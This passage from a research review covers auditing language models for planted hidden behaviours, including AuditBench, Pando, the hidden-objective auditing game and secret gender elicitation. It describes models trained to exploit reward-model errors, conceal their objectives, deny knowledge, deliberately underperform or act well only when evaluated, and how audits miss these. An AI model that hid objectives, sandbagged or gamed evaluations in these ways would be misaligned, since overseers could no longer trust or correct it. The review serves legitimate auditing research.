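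Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note from November, reports that DCWP has more money and staff, a new data analysis division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Its lawyers evidently consider those tools a legal risk, but their advice is not evidence that more employers have begun publishing their audits.

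## Audits of models whose hidden behaviour is known

Arcuschin and colleagues chose 40 biases, told a model to apply each one in secret, and found 34 of them with their search. They could measure this success rate because they already knew all 40. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary model, so an auditor who finds three biases in it can't tell how many others it has. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a model and score auditors, who aren't told what the behaviour is, on finding it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

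An auditor's score is meaningful only if incidental clues don't give the hidden behaviour away. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looks for flaws planted in medical prediction models. Its only tool is a calculator that returns a model's prediction for any inputs the auditor makes up. The researchers added the flaws inside this tool and checked beforehand that flawed and clean models replied in the same form, so that an odd error message could not reveal which models they had altered.

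Because researchers know the model's hidden behaviour, they can also compare kinds of access. They can give one auditor only the model's outputs and another its weights, and see which finds more.

### The argument for looking inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for giving auditors access to a model's internals in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor who can only send prompts has to guess which ones matter. The auditor may find a fault this way but can't rule one out. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. The auditor can't rely on the model's own explanations either.

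An auditor with the weights has more options. She can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards failure, and so find nonsense strings that no person would think to type. She can train the model a little more to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. She can also look for particular information in the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to the user's politics. With prompts alone, an auditor can only collect examples of its answers. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both alike.

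Auditors will rarely get that evidence. A model that can discuss politics has to keep track of what the user has said, so a classifier will usually find this information whether or not it affects the model's answers. A classifier's failure can also mislead, as it did with word vectors from which researchers had tried to erase gender.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because outputs are direct evidence of how a system behaves, whatever is inside it. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough. It is still unclear how much auditors gain in practice from tools that require access to a model's internals. Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, before most of the relevant experiments had been run. Those experiments mainly concern interpretability tools, so they have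 little bearing on the arguments about attacks and further training.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's ratings to score answers. Reward models have systematic errors, and a chatbot can raise its score by exploiting them instead of being more helpful. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit such errors and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

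The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This result fits Casper's argument well, but it comes from one model and only one team that was limited to queries. We also can't tell from this result whether the successful teams needed the weights, because they had the training data too.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model so that others could test auditing methods on it. Language models can also replace the human players. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It solved the game in only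 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 target models instead of one. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as behaving that way. When asked, the models' answers often revealed the behaviour, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

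The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows some of the success rates, averaged over all the models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outside | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue a plain text | Outside | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | Outside | 53.2% |
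| Supply the first words of the model's answer | Outside | 51.6% |
| Push the activations towards honesty | Inside | 22.3% |

The second outside tool worked well on the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator tested how it treated people from different companies. The investigator found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training. None of the inside tools helped with this behaviour.

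The inside tools did help with some models. A sparse autoencoder showed activity related to AI regulation in a model trained to be sceptical of it, which raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Two of the outside tools reached 15 in 16. Pushing the activations towards honesty hurt the investigation, because the models often claimed faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads.

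The three best tools had an advantage unrelated to access, because a helper model wrote many varied inputs for them. Without this help, they did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text tool without a helper, the investigator never used it. The researchers had also refined the inside tools, but the results partly measure how well someone had organized the questioning. The scoring also doesn't penalize an investigator for getting nine guesses out of ten wrong, whereas a real auditor who accused a company of nine biases that didn't exist would soon lose credibility.

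The researchers' method of planting the behaviour affected the success rate about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger one. With documents and weak concealment, the five inside tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With strong concealment, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

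Auditors with only black-box access can miss hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which such auditors failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### A secret about the user's gender

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained some models to answer questions about health, lifestyle and other topics as if the user were a woman, and others as if the user were a man. They also trained the models to deny knowing the user's gender. This hidden behaviour is similar to the associations in word embeddings, because each model encodes a gender and uses it in its answers.

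A small auditing model then had to guess the gender. When the researchers asked the trained model directly, it usually refused to answer, but its activations often contained signs of the gender, and tools that read them improved the auditor's guesses. Readings from the original model, before this training, did not improve the guesses, so the signal came from the training. The auditor did better still with a method that did not read activations. When the researchers wrote the opening words of an answer revealing the gender and let the trained model finish the sentence, the auditor guessed correctly more than 90% of the time.

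### Pando: car-buying rules with and without explanations

In these studies, a clever prompt could often get the answer out of the model. A tool that examines the model's internals may therefore seem useful only because it leads the auditor to ask better questions. To address this, in *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled how much a model's explanations reveal. They trained 720 small models based on Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions using randomly generated rules.

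In the car-purchase scenario, the model reads a description with ten fields and recommends whether to buy. One description is of a new black 2020 BMW with 300 horsepower, all-wheel drive, a leather interior and a price of $50,000. The hidden rule depends on only one to four of the fields, and it is random, so it doesn't have to make sense. An invented rule with two fields would be to buy a new car if it costs less than $55,000 and a used car if it costs more.

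A third of the models learned to give honest reasons, such as "yes, because the car is new and costs less than $55,000". Another third learned only the decisions. The rest learned to give confident reasons that cited fields with no effect on the decision, such as the BMW's colour and horsepower. All the models followed their hidden rules at least 95% of the time.

The auditor received a model's decisions on ten randomly chosen cars. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from them, and GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other cars. Some auditors also received one extra kind of information, from either outside or inside the model. The outside information was the model's own explanation, which the researchers obtained by writing its decision followed by "because" and having the model continue the text. The inside information came from interpretability tools. Two of these tools use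 gradients, which measure how much the balance between yes and no would shift if the vector for each word changed slightly. Relevance patching is a refined form of the same calculation.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over car purchases and two other scenarios. The margins of error are about two points.

| Extra information | No explanations | Honest | Misleading |
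|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were honest, asking the model for them worked at least as well as every method that examined its internals. When they were absent or misleading, the gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points, but the sparse autoencoder and the other internal tools gave no reliable gain. Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent try 78 variations over about 25 hours, for around $600. The best one scored only one or two points higher than relevance patching.

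A simple program with no access to the model's internals did almost as well as relevance patching. It used only the fact that the rules were decision trees, which are short sequences of tests such as "Is it new?" and "Does it cost less than $55,000?". It generated many such trees, kept those that fitted the ten decisions and took a majority vote. It was right 77.1% of the time when there were no explanations and 78.5% when they were misleading. Relevance patching, the best tool with inside access, therefore helped little more than knowing what kind of rule to expect, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know.

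The gradient methods look better at showing whether a field affects the decision at all, which matters more for discrimination. Without explanations, relevance patching raised the auditor's F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. Much of this gain disappears in the predictions because the auditor still needs exact cut-offs, such as the $55,000. Someone checking whether a hiring model uses gender would not need the cut-offs.

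The other tools failed because they can show that a model has encoded a piece of information, such as the BMW's colour, but not whether that information affected the decision. In the car-purchase models, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the relevance patching scores. It accounted for 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they would predict, while the identity of the field accounted for 47%. The sparse autoencoder's scores distinguished the fields in the rule from the others no better than chance.

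The design handicapped outside auditors in one respect by not letting them choose which cars to ask about. An auditor with that choice would run a paired-input test, describing the same BMW once as new and once as used. The models were also small, and every relevant field in their inputs was labelled, whereas in a real application an auditor may have to discover that a college or a turn of phrase is a proxy for race.

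### A limit on what inside access can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a bound on the value of inside access. Suppose an auditor already makes the best possible use of a model's past answers and explanations. A tool's output can then improve her predictions only if it contains information about the model's next decision that she doesn't already have, and the less of it there is, the smaller the possible gain. In symbols:

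0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

D is the record of queries and answers, V is the model's explanation, W is the output of the inside tool, X is a new input, and Y is the model's decision on X. Acc* is the highest accuracy anyone could reach in predicting Y from X and the information in brackets. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information W adds about Y once D, V and X are known.

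The left side holds because an auditor can always ignore the tool. For the right side, suppose she thinks the model will say yes with probability p. Her best guess is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|, so the tool can't raise her accuracy by more than the average change it makes to p. Pinsker's inequality bounds that average change in terms of the information the tool provides.

If honest explanations reveal the whole car-buying rule, then the rule and the car's description determine the decision on any new car, so I = 0 and looking inside the model gains nothing. Otherwise, a little information can allow a noticeable gain. With natural logarithms, a fair coin toss carries 0.69 units of information, and a tool that provides only 0.005 could raise accuracy by up to √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The bound is therefore most useful for identifying cases where inside access would not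 help.

The bound also applies only to an ideal auditor. GPT-5.1 was not one, since the tree-voting program usually did better with the same ten decisions. A tool can help a real auditor by more than the bound allows if it points out something she could have worked out from the outputs but missed.

### Judging explanations by whether they predict

Predictions can also test explanations of behaviour that nobody planted. The true causes of an ordinary model's behaviour are usually unknown, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, August 2026) judged an explanation by whether it helps predict how the model's answers change when someone edits the prompt.

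In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code with a function called randomNum(max, min). The model's answer gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. If the misleading names "max" and "min" cause the error, renaming them should prevent it. When they were renamed "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

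The researchers automated such investigations. One language model looked for odd behaviour in real conversations, and an agent tested possible causes by editing the prompts. This produced thousands of claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points.

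Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how likely each claim was to be true, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading the target model's activations. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two were networks trained to describe activations in words or answer questions about them. None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't benefit from the tools either.

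The tools usually detected both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's descriptions stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour. As in Pando, the tools could find information the model encoded but could not identify which of it the model used.

The study left out gradients, the one approach that helped in Pando, and edits to the activations, like those of Karvonen and Marks. It excluded the edits because making the change comes close to running the experiment that the auditor is supposed to predict. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to send prompts could test these claims directly. The tools would be most valuable where no such test exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognized that it was being evaluated.

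After training on the results of earlier edits, Qwen3-8B became much better at predicting which edits would change its own answers, but a different model trained on the same results predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. The training evidently taught both models how Qwen behaves, and Qwen showed no sign of having special access to its own workings.

### Whether the results carry over to ordinary associations

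A model learns to associate nurses with women from a vast number of sentences, most of them about something else, but a planted behaviour usually comes from brief training on one subject, which can make it unrealistically easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran random web text through 33 such models, before and after the behaviour was added, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. The difference reflected the subject of the training even though the text was unrelated. When they amplified this difference in a model trained to love cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model started writing about coffee for cat lovers.

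With this information and five queries, an auditing agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 queries. But the kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. An auditor looking for a stereotype learned during the original training also wouldn't have an earlier version of the model without the stereotype for comparison.

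Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Cywiński's team had to revise an earlier draft because, without such mixing, the tools that examine a model's internals were unrealistically effective at uncovering one of the team's other planted secrets.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the problem more systematically in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, including a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often with every method. The tools that examine a model's internals still did far better on some versions than on others. The most realistic version, in which the researchers worked the behaviour into the model's regular training data, was among the hardest for most tools.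 In another experiment, models learned the behaviour by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. A tool that answers questions about activations identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in the imitators, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Mixing in unrelated text, however, lowered this tool's accuracy in only two of eight comparisons and raised it in two others.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from an audit of medical language models with planted biases about race, gender and age. All three inside tools helped the auditor find the racial biases, but one made the age biases harder to find. Auditors with outside access did better on models whose output mentioned the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79), so their success also depends on how the researchers built the model.

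Planting a behaviour can make outside methods look more effective than they are in other ways too. In AuditBench, having a model continue plain text worked best on models whose behaviour had been planted by training on documents, presumably because they reproduced parts of those documents. A model that learned a stereotype from ordinary writing has no such documents to reproduce. The results therefore don't show that outside methods would also perform best on associations learned that way.

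Zhong and colleagues argue that failures are more informative, because a tool that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to manage the harder problems of a real audit. This argument is reasonable for hidden rules, but less so for gender and race. The rules in Pando came from brief extra training, and the sparse autoencoders were trained on the version of Gemma from before that training. Gender is part of how people write about almost everything, and Karvonen and Marks reduced its effect on hiring decisions by editing activations in models where nobody had planted a bias. A tool's failure to find a car-buying rule is therefore only weak evidence that it would miss a stereotype.
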